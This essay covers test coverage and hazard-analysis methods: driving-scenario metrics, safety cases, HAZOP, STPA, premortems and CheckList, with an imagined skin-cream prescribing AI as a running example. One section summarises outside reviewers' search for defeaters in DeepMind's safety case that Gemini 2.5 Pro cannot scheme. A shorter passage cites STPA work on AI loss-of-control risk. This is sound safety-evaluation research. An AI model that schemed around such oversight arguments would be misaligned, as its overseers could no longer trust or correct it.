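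Pairwise testing needs fewer tests, but it misses many larger combinations. Each test contains 120 sets of three values, so 45 tests can cover at most 5,400 of the 15,000 possible sets, or 36%. In the Uber crash in Tempe, a pedestrian was pushing a bicycle away from any crossing. A pairwise suite could have included every two of those features without including all three together. It would still include the conditions for any fault that depends on only one or two particular values.

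Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, tried pairwise testing on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Their description of highway driving had 197 features and allowed about 152 trillion concrete scenarios. An algorithm achieved pairwise coverage with only 80 scenarios. They then made 62 faulty versions of the software, each with one artificial error, and counted how many versions each test suite exposed.

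The pairwise suites exposed more faults than suites of seven scenarios that included every feature. But suites of 80 random scenarios had a similar median score, so most of the improvement probably came from running more tests. Random tests can cover most pairs by chance; in the ten-attribute example, 45 of them would cover about 84% on average. The random suites did vary more in quality, which is a good reason for a developer who runs only one suite to use a pairwise one.

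The same work shows how an assumption can get into the description. To make speed, rain and temperature countable, the researchers had divided each into three ranges, assuming that the software behaves the same way throughout a range. When they instead drew exact values at random, small test suites exposed more faults, which showed that differences within the experts' ranges affected the software's behavior.

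### Coverage of German motorway traffic

Test designers often take scenarios from recordings of real traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes several measures of how much the recordings and the scenarios include. The researchers tried the measures on HighD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in or overtaking.

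The first measure uses tags, which are labels for details such as "truck" or "vehicle in front in the left lane". Let $K$ be the number of combinations of one tag and one category, and $m_i$ the number of scenarios that have the $i$-th combination. If the developer wants at least $n$ examples of every combination, then

$$\text{tag coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\min(m_i,\, n)}{n}.$$

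The minimum stops a common combination from making up for a rare one, so 100,000 examples of one car following another don't raise the score for a category with too few trucks. The 18 tags and ten categories made 180 combinations. Coverage was 100% for $n = 10$. The rarest combination had 12 examples, so the score starts to fall at $n = 13$, and it is about 96.6% for $n = 100$ based on the published counts.

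The other measures start from the recordings instead of a list of tags.

| Measure | What it counts | When it reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Tag-based | Examples of each tag in each category | With up to 12 examples required |
| Time-based | Recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario | Only with an extra category for having no vehicle ahead |
| Actor-based | Nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario | Only for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 m ahead |

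Measured by time, the ten categories covered only about 75% of the recordings, and adding "no leading vehicle" would cover the rest. All ten described an interaction with another vehicle, so none included driving along an open lane, about the most ordinary thing a car does on a motorway. Speech datasets trimmed to the speech leave out silence in much the same way. The researchers could see the gap because they compared the categories with everything in the recordings, including the parts that matched no category.

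The actor-based score fell below 100% even for vehicles 15 m ahead in the same lane, because in a traffic jam these include the second car ahead. It dropped much further when the researchers counted vehicles in other lanes or behind. This gap is serious only if the automated car needs to react to those vehicles.

A perfect score is also easy to get by accident. De Gelder and colleagues note that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every moment but leave out nearly everything of interest. The score also rises when software detects scenarios that are not there.

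Some of the same researchers later surveyed the field in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025). They found six main types of measure: completeness, coverage, criticality (how dangerous a scenario is), diversity, exposure (how often it occurs) and complexity. They sorted coverage measures by whether the result is a percentage and whether 100% is achievable. An achievable 100% tells testers when to stop, but someone usually has to fix the list of things to cover in advance. One measure with an achievable 100% considers each parameter separately, so five tests could reach 100% in the ten-attribute example. A low score can also be harmless, as when the missing combination is rain inside a tunnel.

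In June 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO 34505, a standard on evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. It includes methods for judging how well the tests cover the technical requirements and the operational domain. ISO sets requirements for most steps, such as checking the traceability of test cases, but only makes recommendations for coverage. A compulsory coverage percentage would probably have achieved little, because coverage scores depend so much on the chosen categories.

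### Completeness as a separate question

Coverage is the share of a described set of situations that the tests include. Completeness means that the description itself includes every situation that matters. In *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) treat coverage as a percentage and completeness as yes or no. They call a set of scenario categories sufficiently complete for a given use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. In the 2025 survey, de Gelder and colleagues instead mostly use "completeness" to mean that the description of a single scenario has all the necessary details, such as speeds and lighting.

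No formula gives a yes-or-no answer about all traffic, so Glasmacher and colleagues build an argument in goal structuring notation, which sets it out as a tree. The main claim, that the set of categories is complete, is at the top, and each branch divides a claim into smaller ones until they can be settled with evidence. One smaller claim is that all the "base scenarios", elementary interactions between the car and one other road user, are defined. The researchers look for evidence against each claim. If they find a situation that no base scenario describes, the base-scenario claim fails, and so does every claim that depends on it.

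The evidence can come from knowledge of the car. Radar can't detect colour, for instance, so a description for a car that has only radar can safely leave out the colours of other vehicles. The evidence can also come from recordings. The researchers used software to assign base scenarios to 13,499 trajectories of road users at four urban intersections. The software identified 59,253 base scenarios, covering every second of the recordings.

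This test is stricter than it may appear, because the rules had to define each base scenario by what it includes, not by what it excludes. A category such as "non-vehicle" would have included a horse, a fallen ladder and anything else unexpected, hiding the gap. The "driving on motorway" category has the same fault.

The result is still narrow. Glasmacher and colleagues say that four intersections are far from enough for any reasonable driving domain. They also assumed that the car responds only to how objects move, and they left perception aside, so their argument doesn't cover a car that sees a pedestrian but takes them for a bicycle. They concede that unforeseen scenarios cannot be identified by argument alone, without outside information. A description that is complete today may also become incomplete as new kinds of road user appear.

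### Situations seen only once

Glasmacher and colleagues also plotted how many different base scenarios they had found as they went through more of the recordings. The curve rose quickly and then levelled off. How steep it still is at the end indicates how likely the next observation is to be something new, and a simple formula estimates this. If a record contains $N$ observations, and $N_1$ types of situation occur in it exactly once, then

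$$P(\text{next observation is a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next situation belongs to a type not yet recorded. Suppose a company records 10,000 situations, sorts them into types, and finds that 25 types occur only once. The chance is then about 25 in 10,000, or 0.25%.

This is because 25 of the 10,000 observations are of a type that appears only once. Any of those 25 would have been new if it had come last. Nothing sets the last observation apart from the others, so about the same share of future ones should be new.

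If each situation has a 0.25% chance of being an unrecorded type, a car that meets 50 situations an hour will meet an unrecorded type about once every eight hours, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars will do so about 125 times an hour. Most of these encounters will probably be harmless, and the estimate doesn't separate new hazards from harmless novelties such as a new type of lorry.

The formula also assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions in which the cars will later drive. If a test car passes the same unusual roadworks five times in one afternoon, that type of situation is counted five times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low. Recordings made in summer can't give the chance of meeting something new in winter.

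The estimated chance of meeting a new category of scenario depends heavily on how fine the categories are. In the HighD study, the rarest of the ten categories had 819 scenarios. Because no category occurred only once, the estimate is zero, even though a quarter of the recorded moments fitted none of the ten.

### The attribute nobody listed

Each of these figures is relative to a description that people wrote. Suppose the developer with ten attributes somehow runs all 9,765,625 combinations and reports 100% coverage. Later it learns that an eleventh attribute matters, also with five values, and that every test used the same one. The tests covered only a fifth of the combinations. With two such attributes, they would have covered a twenty-fifth. The reported score was still 100% because an attribute that nobody listed is left out of both the count of combinations tested and the count of possible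 combinations.

In the HighD study, none of the 18 tags refers to weather, light or any road user other than cars and trucks, so a person walking along the hard shoulder couldn't have lowered the tag-based score. The researchers meant the study as an illustration and expect real applications to use many more tags, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

A coverage scheme can omit entire groups of attributes. Birkemeyer and colleagues used a scheme with five layers: the road, its equipment (such as signs), temporary changes (such as construction sites), moving road users, and the weather. Glasmacher and colleagues used a later scheme with a sixth layer for digital information. A developer who had fully covered the first five layers could not have told from the score that a sixth was missing.

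There are three main replies to this objection, and each has some force.

Real-world driving data contain things that no designer thought to list, such as the open lane in the HighD recordings. A company benefits from this only if it keeps the moments that match no category and has someone look at them. Recordings are much less useful for rare events. Cruise estimated that a collision like its own would happen up to once per 10 million miles, which gives it at most about a 0.25% chance of appearing in 40,000 km of driving. Recordings also omit whatever the equipment can't detect. A drone that tracks vehicles from above won't record that the low sun was blinding a vehicle's camera.

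Monitoring after release provides far more data, and ISO added a clause on it to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. The developer has to define the monitoring process before release. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, devices in the car can record emergency reactions and unexpected driver takeovers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) includes another activity in its summary of the standard, which is checking whether the estimate of remaining risk at release was accurate. But monitoring after release exposes the public to whatever the tests missed. The recorders also need a trigger, and a car that confidently does the wrong thing may not produce one. Waymo's school bus violations, for example, caused no collisions.

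The third reply is to take scenarios from people outside the company. De Gelder and colleagues describe a European framework that gives testers access to several scenario databases with different owners. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), by the French government's transport directorate (DGITM), explains that EU regulation 2022/1426 prescribes some situations, including crossing pedestrians, roadworks and police officers. The regulation also requires manufacturers to generate scenarios for other "reasonably foreseeable critical situations". DGITM compares the prescribed situations to a driving exam because the car has to handle them however rarely they occur.

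DGITM also recommends that testers combine road environments, manoeuvres and possible causes of a collision without first asking which combinations are likely, and then carry every result into the risk analysis, even if only to label it "implausible". A reviewer could then see what the company had dismissed and ask why. However, an outside list only helps with gaps that its authors don't share. Databases built on the same five or six layers could easily omit the same things.

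### Language models and agents

A general chatbot has nothing like an operational design domain, because its users can type whatever they want. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, may have a short, well-defined list of tools, but the web pages, files and messages it encounters are as open-ended as the questions people ask a chatbot. Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest that their method could be extended to AI systems in other fields. They demonstrate it on two logical driving scenarios, so applying it to language models is still a proposal.

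Narrow products are better candidates for this approach. The developers of Nolla's acne system could define its domain by skin type, severity, other medicines, lighting and image quality. Pairwise testing would then be straightforward, as would testing cases just outside the domain, such as a photograph that shows no skin or never arrives. If the medical benchmarks had followed the engineers' rule that a car must recognise when it has left its domain, they would have included a test with a missing image.

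Developers could also copy the time-based measure. A company that transcribes meetings could sort every second of a sample of recordings into categories such as one speaker, several speakers and music. Silence would show up as seconds that fit none of them, just as the open lane did. The check would be less reliable for a medical chatbot. The message "What does this X-ray show?" fits a category for questions about X-rays, so a failed upload would look like any other request unless the log also records whether an image was attached.

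The Good–Turing estimate depends on sorting requests into types, and requests in ordinary language have no natural types. If each different wording counts as a type, nearly every request occurs once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only types are questions and instructions, the estimate is zero. A company could choose types between these extremes, keep them fixed, and track the estimate over time. A sudden rise would suggest that people had started using the product in new ways, even if the value of the estimate meant little by itself.

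Another advantage of driving is that its scenarios can be ordered by quantities such as speed, so a test of one is some evidence about its neighbours. A car that stops for a pedestrian at 43 km/h will probably also stop at 42, although the cruise control experiments show that this can fail. Rewordings of a question have no such order, and in Google DeepMind's exam of easy tasks, a failure by one of the best models usually didn't extend to similar prompts. A test of one wording is therefore weaker evidence about another, so the same percentage of coverage should give less confidence in a language model than in a car.

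Monitoring is also harder for AI assistants than for cars. A car's sensors register a collision or a sudden stop, but a court case invented by an assistant looks real until somebody checks it. A company that monitors an assistant for complaints and error messages will mostly find the failures that users noticed. To find the others, it has to check a random sample of conversations, including those in which nothing seems to have gone wrong.

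## Methods for writing down what a test takes for granted

A company can find some gaps in an evaluation suite without running new tests, by writing down the assumptions behind its existing results. Exam designers, safety engineers and intelligence analysts have each developed methods for listing such assumptions. None can produce a complete list, but they lead people to look for different kinds of assumptions.

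An imaginary product can show how these methods differ. An AI system, much like the one in the Utah acne pilot, can either prescribe any of six skin creams or refer the patient to a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire on a phone and send a photograph. The company tested the system on 2,000 past cases from a dermatology clinic, all with clear photographs, and the system made the same choice as the clinic's doctors in 96% of them. The company wants to conclude that the system can prescribe without a doctor's approval.

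### Kane's validity argument

Michael Kane's method, which the nursing exam board uses to defend its exam, starts with a written list of every step between a candidate's answers and the decision about that candidate. A licensing exam usually involves four steps, and each needs its own evidence. Kane and two co-authors explain the method in a chapter of *Testing in the Professions* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2017).

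| Step | Claim | What has to be true in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 96% of the system's answers were right | The doctors chose correctly, and no other cream would have been just as good |
| Generalisation | The system would do about as well on other cases of this kind | The 2,000 cases are a fair sample, and the system would give the same answers on another run |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well with people who use the app | Home photographs resemble clinic ones, patients answer truthfully, and the photograph arrives |
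| Decision | It can prescribe without approval | 96% is high enough, and the other 4% includes no dangerous mistakes |

The designer then looks for hidden assumptions and spends the most effort on the weakest step. The argument fails if any step is false. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the four steps and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

Filling in the table suggests some inexpensive checks. Someone should read the 80 cases in which the system disagreed with the doctors, because the percentage doesn't show how bad those choices were. The company should also run the cases again. Kane and his co-authors remark that exam bodies often ignore whether a candidate would do equally well on another occasion. Repeating 2,000 cases on a computer would cost far less than bringing thousands of nurses back for a second exam.

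The chapter also points out that a licensing exam is better at showing that someone is not ready than at showing that they are. Candidates who can't solve simplified problems on paper will probably struggle with real ones, but those who can may still lack something the exam didn't cover. Exam bodies can accept this limitation because the exam is only one of several checks, but the skin cream company is relying on its test alone.

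The method leaves the designer to fill in the extrapolation row. The missing photograph belongs there, but a designer who has never thought about failed uploads could write only that "the test cases resemble real ones." For the nursing exam, NCSBN cites evidence such as scoring every exam twice, estimating how many pass or fail decisions would stay the same on a parallel exam, and keeping conditions the same at every test centre. It had no reason to add that candidates would notice if a question appeared without its text.

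*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning benchmarks and lists the conditions that different conclusions require, such as having enough data and measuring the relevant features. This guidance is useful, but someone still has to know which features are relevant. No experiment seems to have compared how many hidden assumptions designers find with and without Kane's method. Its use in licensing shows that organisations can carry it out, but not that it helps them find assumptions they would otherwise miss.

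### Safety cases and lists of prompts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers divide its main claim into smaller ones, as in the completeness argument for driving scenarios. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail even if the evidence is accurate.

In the example, the company might claim that no patient receives a cream that is unsafe during pregnancy. It would support this with a second claim, that the system identifies which patients are pregnant, and support that claim by pointing to a question in the app. A reviewer could quickly list three defeaters: a patient may not yet know that she is pregnant, she may become pregnant after answering, or she may be filling in the form for her sister. The company can change the app to deal with each of these, or accept the remaining risk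 and say so.

Reviewers can only challenge claims they can see, however, and a safety case may never mention that a photograph has to arrive. This is one reason to give developers a list of prompts. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous vehicle safety, lists many topics that a developer's safety case should address. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, describe the standard's prompts as versions of the question "Have you considered this?" A developer may still decide that a topic doesn't matter, but has to consider it first.

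A medical version of the list could include questions about inputs that are missing, out of date or from the wrong person. With it, the skin cream company would find the failed upload at once. Like the outside scenario lists for driving, the medical list would still omit whatever its writers had overlooked. Most of the detail in UL 4600 concerns vehicles and doesn't carry over to a prescribing app.

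Wagner and Carlan would also attach measurements to the claims, so that the developer learns when one of them is false. If the skin cream company writes down that every prescription depends on a photograph, an engineer can count the prescriptions that have no image file in the log. One such prescription would disprove the claim. Nobody can monitor an assumption that exists only in a designer's head, which is probably the best practical argument for writing down even the dullest assumptions.

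Wagner and Carlan don't report how many hazards their framework or UL 4600 has uncovered. They also work for a company that helped write the standard and advises vehicle developers, so their support for it isn't independent.

### What six outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) gives a detailed account of one search for defeaters in a safety case. Google DeepMind had published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked certain abilities it would need to cause severe harm. Six outsiders examined that argument, each working about one day a week for three months.

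The reviewers read the safety case separately and listed their concerns before discussing them. They then asked what the top claim covered. It wasn't clear whether "the model" included tools, memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, checked every element for defeaters, and criticised each other's work.

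The team also searched for real events that contradicted the argument's assumptions. One was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases, ordinary checks had failed to stop a harmful change.

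To compare the tests with the claim, the reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For evidence $E$ and a claim $C$, this is the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

Two people assessed DeepMind's results and judged that the results gave moderate support to claims about the specific tasks tested, but only weak support to wider claims about what the model could do in use. They didn't publish ratios because the probabilities would have been too subjective. They found the work a useful discipline but could not use the outputs directly.

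The ratio is easier to judge in the skin cream example. Let $C$ be the claim that the system asks for a photograph when none arrives, and $E$ the score of 96%. Every test case included a photograph, so a system that never asks for one would get about the same score as a system that always asks when none arrives. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the score is almost no evidence for or against $C$.

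The review shows that outsiders can find substantial gaps with about four person-months of work and very little help from the developer. It doesn't show that the method was responsible for finding them, because no other team reviewed the same safety case in a different way. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, also helped develop the method. DeepMind may have intended the safety case as research rather than as the basis for a real decision, in which case some of the missing detail is less serious.

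### HAZOP and its guide words

Safety cases depend on someone having already identified the hazards. Chemical engineers can identify them with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. According to Rausand (2005), the company ICI laid the basis for the method in 1963, and the first guide appeared in 1977. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* summarises how a team divides a system into parts and steps, then uses guide words to find ways each one could depart from the designers' intent.

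In a chemical plant, "no flow" means a blocked pipe, "more flow" means too much liquid, "less flow" means too little, and "reverse flow" means liquid running backwards. "Other than" covers something different happening, such as the wrong chemical in the pipe. For each combination, the team discusses possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, then decides whether to change anything. The same words work for the step where a photograph travels from the patient to the AI.

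| Guide word | What might happen | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No | The upload fails | Send the questionnaire without an image |
| More | The patient sends several photographs | Include two different faces |
| Less | The photograph is dark or shows only part of the face | Crop and darken some of the test images |
| Reverse | The patient sends back the sample picture that the app displayed | Submit the app's own picture |
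| Other than | The photograph shows a foot, a dog or another person | Submit each of these |

The first word, "no", leads to the missing photograph, which the validity argument and the safety case could both omit. The team doesn't have to suspect that uploads fail, because it tries "no" on every step, whether or not that seems sensible. "Reverse" is harder to apply here, and another team might have interpreted it differently or skipped it.

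The work is tedious but feasible. If the app has eight steps with three properties each, five guide words produce 120 combinations, which would take the team six hours at three minutes each. Many combinations will be meaningless, but people should reject those one by one, because some that look meaningless may reveal an assumption.

HAZOP is weaker when no single step departs from its design. For example, the app and a family doctor may each correctly give a patient a cream, but the two creams together may burn the skin. Some causes, such as a power failure in a plant, also affect many steps at once. The consultancy Primatech therefore recommends examining the process as a whole as well as its parts.

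Unusual conditions are another common gap. Process Improvement Institute, another consultancy, says that when a HAZOP misses something, the client has usually declined to include start-up, shutdown or maintenance. It estimates that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen in such non-routine periods. That estimate comes from a company paid to lead these studies, but the advice seems sensible for software too. The skin cream team should repeat the steps for the first hour after an update and for a day when the photograph server is down.

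Independent evidence about HAZOP is old but fairly informative. For a 1985 thesis, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had analysts study the same object separately and compared their results with other methods and with real accidents. The analyses produced a lot of useful information but left obvious gaps. Suokas attributes these partly to the search procedure, which works more like a set of hints than an algorithm guaranteed to reach every case.

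In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank, then judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified.

| Type of contributing factor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
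| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

These figures cover the four methods together, so HAZOP has no separate score. They may be too high, because the researchers already knew what had happened when they decided what an analyst would have found. An app that prescribes creams has few physical parts, so most of its problems would presumably fall into the two lower categories. Misdiagnosing the state of the process was among the hardest factors to identify. An AI that proceeds as if it has a photograph when it doesn't makes a similar mistake, though a phone app is only loosely comparable to a 1980s chemical plant.

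### STPA and the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method by the engineer Nancy Leveson, assumes that accidents often happen without any part breaking, because whatever controls a process gives the wrong command or lacks the information to give the right one. Thomas argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that older techniques overlook causes such as flawed requirements. This matters for skipped situations because a system can meet all its requirements when nobody wrote one for the situation it is in.

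Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, divide the method into four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, which hazards could lead to them, and where the system's boundary lies.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back.
3. Find the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe.
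4. Work out why someone or something might give the unsafe command anyway.

In the example, the AI can give two commands, "prescribe" and "refer", and its information about the patient comes from the questionnaire, the photograph and any later messages. In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways.

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The AI doesn't refer a patient with a suspicious mole |
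| Given when unsafe | It prescribes a retinoid cream to someone who is pregnant |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It prescribes before the patient has answered the question about allergies |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps renewing an antibiotic cream for a year |

Unstated assumptions tend to appear in the fourth step. Suppose a patient becomes pregnant in the third month of treatment. The AI renews the retinoid because its information is three months old and the diagram has no arrow to bring it newer information. A test suite of single consultations can't reveal this fault. A HAZOP of the first visit would probably miss it too, since every step of that visit went as planned.

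STPA can also reveal the missing photograph, but only if the analysts ask how the AI knows that it has one. They won't ask if they have put the camera and the upload outside the boundary of the analysis. Hagiwara and colleagues focused on how doctors interact with an AI system that helps them make diagnoses. They found hazards such as relying on the AI too heavily or misunderstanding its explanations. They excluded data quality, algorithm failures and image collection. This was reasonable for their purpose, and because they wrote it down, readers can see that someone else has to cover missing images.

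Analysts often turn a hazard into a constraint by negating it. In the same study, the hazard that the clinician relies too heavily on the system becomes the constraint that the clinician must not rely too heavily on it. A tester can't do much with that constraint until somebody decides how much reliance is too much and how to measure it.

Other analysts have begun to use STPA on AI more broadly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the skin cream company switches models, it would have to check whether its old referral rules still suit the new model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to AI tools that themselves perform hazard analysis. The hazards it finds include an unlogged model call and a report emailed while errors remain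 unresolved, both mundane enough for a benchmark designer to overlook.

These studies list hazards but don't compare their lists with what another method would have found. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) says that, outside fields such as autonomous driving, work on hazard analysis for machine learning mostly discusses the method's potential. It also warns that fixed system boundaries limit which risks an analyst considers.

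Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared three methods in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups, which analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. Each group used a different method on each system. The methods were STPA; fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes; and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forwards from each part that might fail.

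| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported safety requirements | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the first row, which they call "recall", by dividing each method's requirements by the total that all three methods produced. A requirement nobody thought of lowers no score, so the row doesn't show how much the students missed. Their three figures also add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that they counted a requirement once for each method that found it. If so, the row shows only that STPA produced the longest lists.

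STPA also took longer, and dividing the first row by the time taken reduces its lead over FMEA to only about 10%. The row on types is better evidence that STPA leads analysts to look in more places, though the researchers sorted the requirements partly with a scheme by Leveson, which may have favoured STPA. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so the comparison depends on nine lists from beginners, and it didn't include HAZOP.

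### Key assumptions checks and premortems

The engineering methods need a diagram or a list of steps. Two methods from other fields need only a conclusion and a group of people, so a small team can try them in an afternoon.

Intelligence analysts use the key assumptions check to examine a judgement before they send it out. They write down the judgement and list everything that must be true for it to hold. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and whether the judgement would survive if it were. They then sort the assumptions into three groups: well supported, true only under certain conditions, and without real support.

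For the skin cream system, a group might write down the assumptions that the person in the photograph is the patient, that patients understand the questions, and that the clinic's patients resemble the app's users. The last assumption probably has little support, because people who visit a dermatologist may have worse acne than people who download an app. The group could check this by comparing the two sets of questionnaires. But no guide word covers a missing photograph, so the group may list what a photograph must look like without writing that there has to be one.

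In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, the leader tells the group to imagine that a year has passed and the project has gone badly wrong. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons why, then the group collects the reasons and decides which to act on.

Here the group might imagine that the state has shut the service down. One person writes that a 13-year-old used a parent's account. Another writes that a phone update began smoothing skin in photographs, so severe acne looked mild. A team working through an engineering diagram could easily miss both, because neither is a fault in the company's own components. The premortem also lets people raise doubts without seeming disloyal to the project. Its likely weakness is that people imagining a scandal favor dramatic causes and may never think of a dull one, such as a blank image file.

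There is little evidence for either method in AI testing. Nobody seems to have measured how many unstated assumptions either one finds in an evaluation suite, or whether the resulting tests catch more failures. The nearest example is the DeepMind review. Its reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and each wrote down their concerns alone before the group discussed them. They thought that writing alone first reduced groupthink, but they had no comparison group.

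### When analysts share the designers' assumptions

All these methods depend on what the people using them can imagine. HAZOP may prompt a team with "less photograph", but someone still has to know that phones can smooth skin in photos. Examples of assumptions that every method would miss are hard to give, because anyone who can name one has already found it.

Using a second team helps, and comparing the two lists gives a rough idea of what remains. Suppose one team finds 40 unstated assumptions, another finds 36, and 30 of them appear on both lists. Together the teams have found 46. If they worked independently and every assumption was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

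$$\frac{40 \times 36}{30} = 48,$$

which leaves about two undiscovered. Two teams of dermatologists would not really be independent, however. They would tend to find the same things and miss the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A large overlap may mean that the list is nearly complete, or only that the teams think alike.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) summarises a European project in which seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams received the same documents and agreed on some common assumptions, but those that ranked hazards by probability could reach completely different conclusions from those that used other approaches. The teams that used probability largely agreed on the ranking, although their estimates of how often the accidents would happen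 differed widely. A company that hired two of those teams might have taken their agreement as confirmation when it partly reflected a shared method.

Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams. Each team apparently couldn't see how much its estimate depended on its own choices. This is a good reason not to trust an analyst who says a list of assumptions is nearly complete.

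Outside reviewers probably help, but the DeepMind review can't show how much. The reviewers added defeaters to those DeepMind had already published, but some of the additions may have come from four more person-months of attention rather than from the reviewers' independence. All six reviewers had strong scientific and technical backgrounds, so they may have shared some of the developer's assumptions. For the skin cream app, a pharmacist, a school nurse and someone who answers customer complaints might add more than a third team of engineers, though this is a guess.

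Records of past failures show what can go wrong without anyone having to imagine it. Suokas and Pyy recommended that plants collect their operating experience systematically and use it alongside the analysis done during design. The skin cream company has no such record before launch, but the clinic that supplied the 2,000 cases does. Its staff will know how often a photograph failed to arrive, and may have removed those cases from the files before handing them over.

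## Trials of tools that help testers think of new cases

Some tools help people write new tests and run them straight away, so testers soon learn whether an idea was any good. A written list of assumptions doesn't show whether a system fails. Researchers have also compared testers with and without these tools, a comparison mostly missing from studies of hazard analysis. The controlled trials with human testers date from 2011 to 2023. The systems they tested are obsolete, but how much difference the tools made still matters.

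### A grid of abilities and test types

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software, in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester draws a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The first type is the minimum functionality test, a set of simple examples that any competent system should pass. The other two change an input and check what happens to the output.

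In one minimum functionality test, software had to recognise that sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" are not negative. The commercial services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed at least 90% of these. BERT, a research model, failed 84.8%. Its 91.5% accuracy on sentences with negation in an ordinary benchmark did not reveal this failure on an easy case.

In the trial, 18 people with some experience in language technology spent two hours testing a version of BERT that judged whether two questions mean the same thing. One group got no help, a second got the list of abilities, and a third got both the list and templates for generating many examples from a single sentence.

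| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for about 80% of the gain in bugs found. Templates multiplied the number of examples by 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. Knowing what to test apparently mattered more than the number of examples, though Ribeiro and colleagues add that some testers had the right idea and missed the bug because they tried too few variations. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a person who had written no tests also rated them and gave nearly the same totals.

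The team behind Microsoft's service also tried CheckList for about five hours. They thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20, which exposed many bugs they hadn't known about, even though the product had already been through many rounds of customer complaints and fixes. The trial had no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing might have found some of those bugs without CheckList.

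CheckList suggests ten abilities to test, which its designers call a starting point. None of them covers a missing input or a question with no valid answer. A team that followed the list closely could fill every cell in the test grid without checking how a model responds when an X-ray is missing.

### Tests that need no answer key

CheckList's other two columns come from metamorphic testing, a technique in which the tester checks whether two answers fit together instead of whether either one is right. Suppose a program scores tweets from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a customer has told an airline that its service "sucks". The tester adds "You are lame." Nobody has to decide what either tweet should score, because the longer one clearly shouldn't score higher. If $s$ is the score, $x$ the original and $x'$ the edited tweet, the program fails when

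$$s(x') - s(x) > 0.1,$$

where the 0.1 allows for small fluctuations. A program that gives 0.20 to the first tweet and 0.35 to the second fails. Google's service failed 34.6% of tests of this kind. Other tests make a change that should have no effect. Adding a random web address or username to a tweet changed 24.8% of the predictions from Amazon's service.

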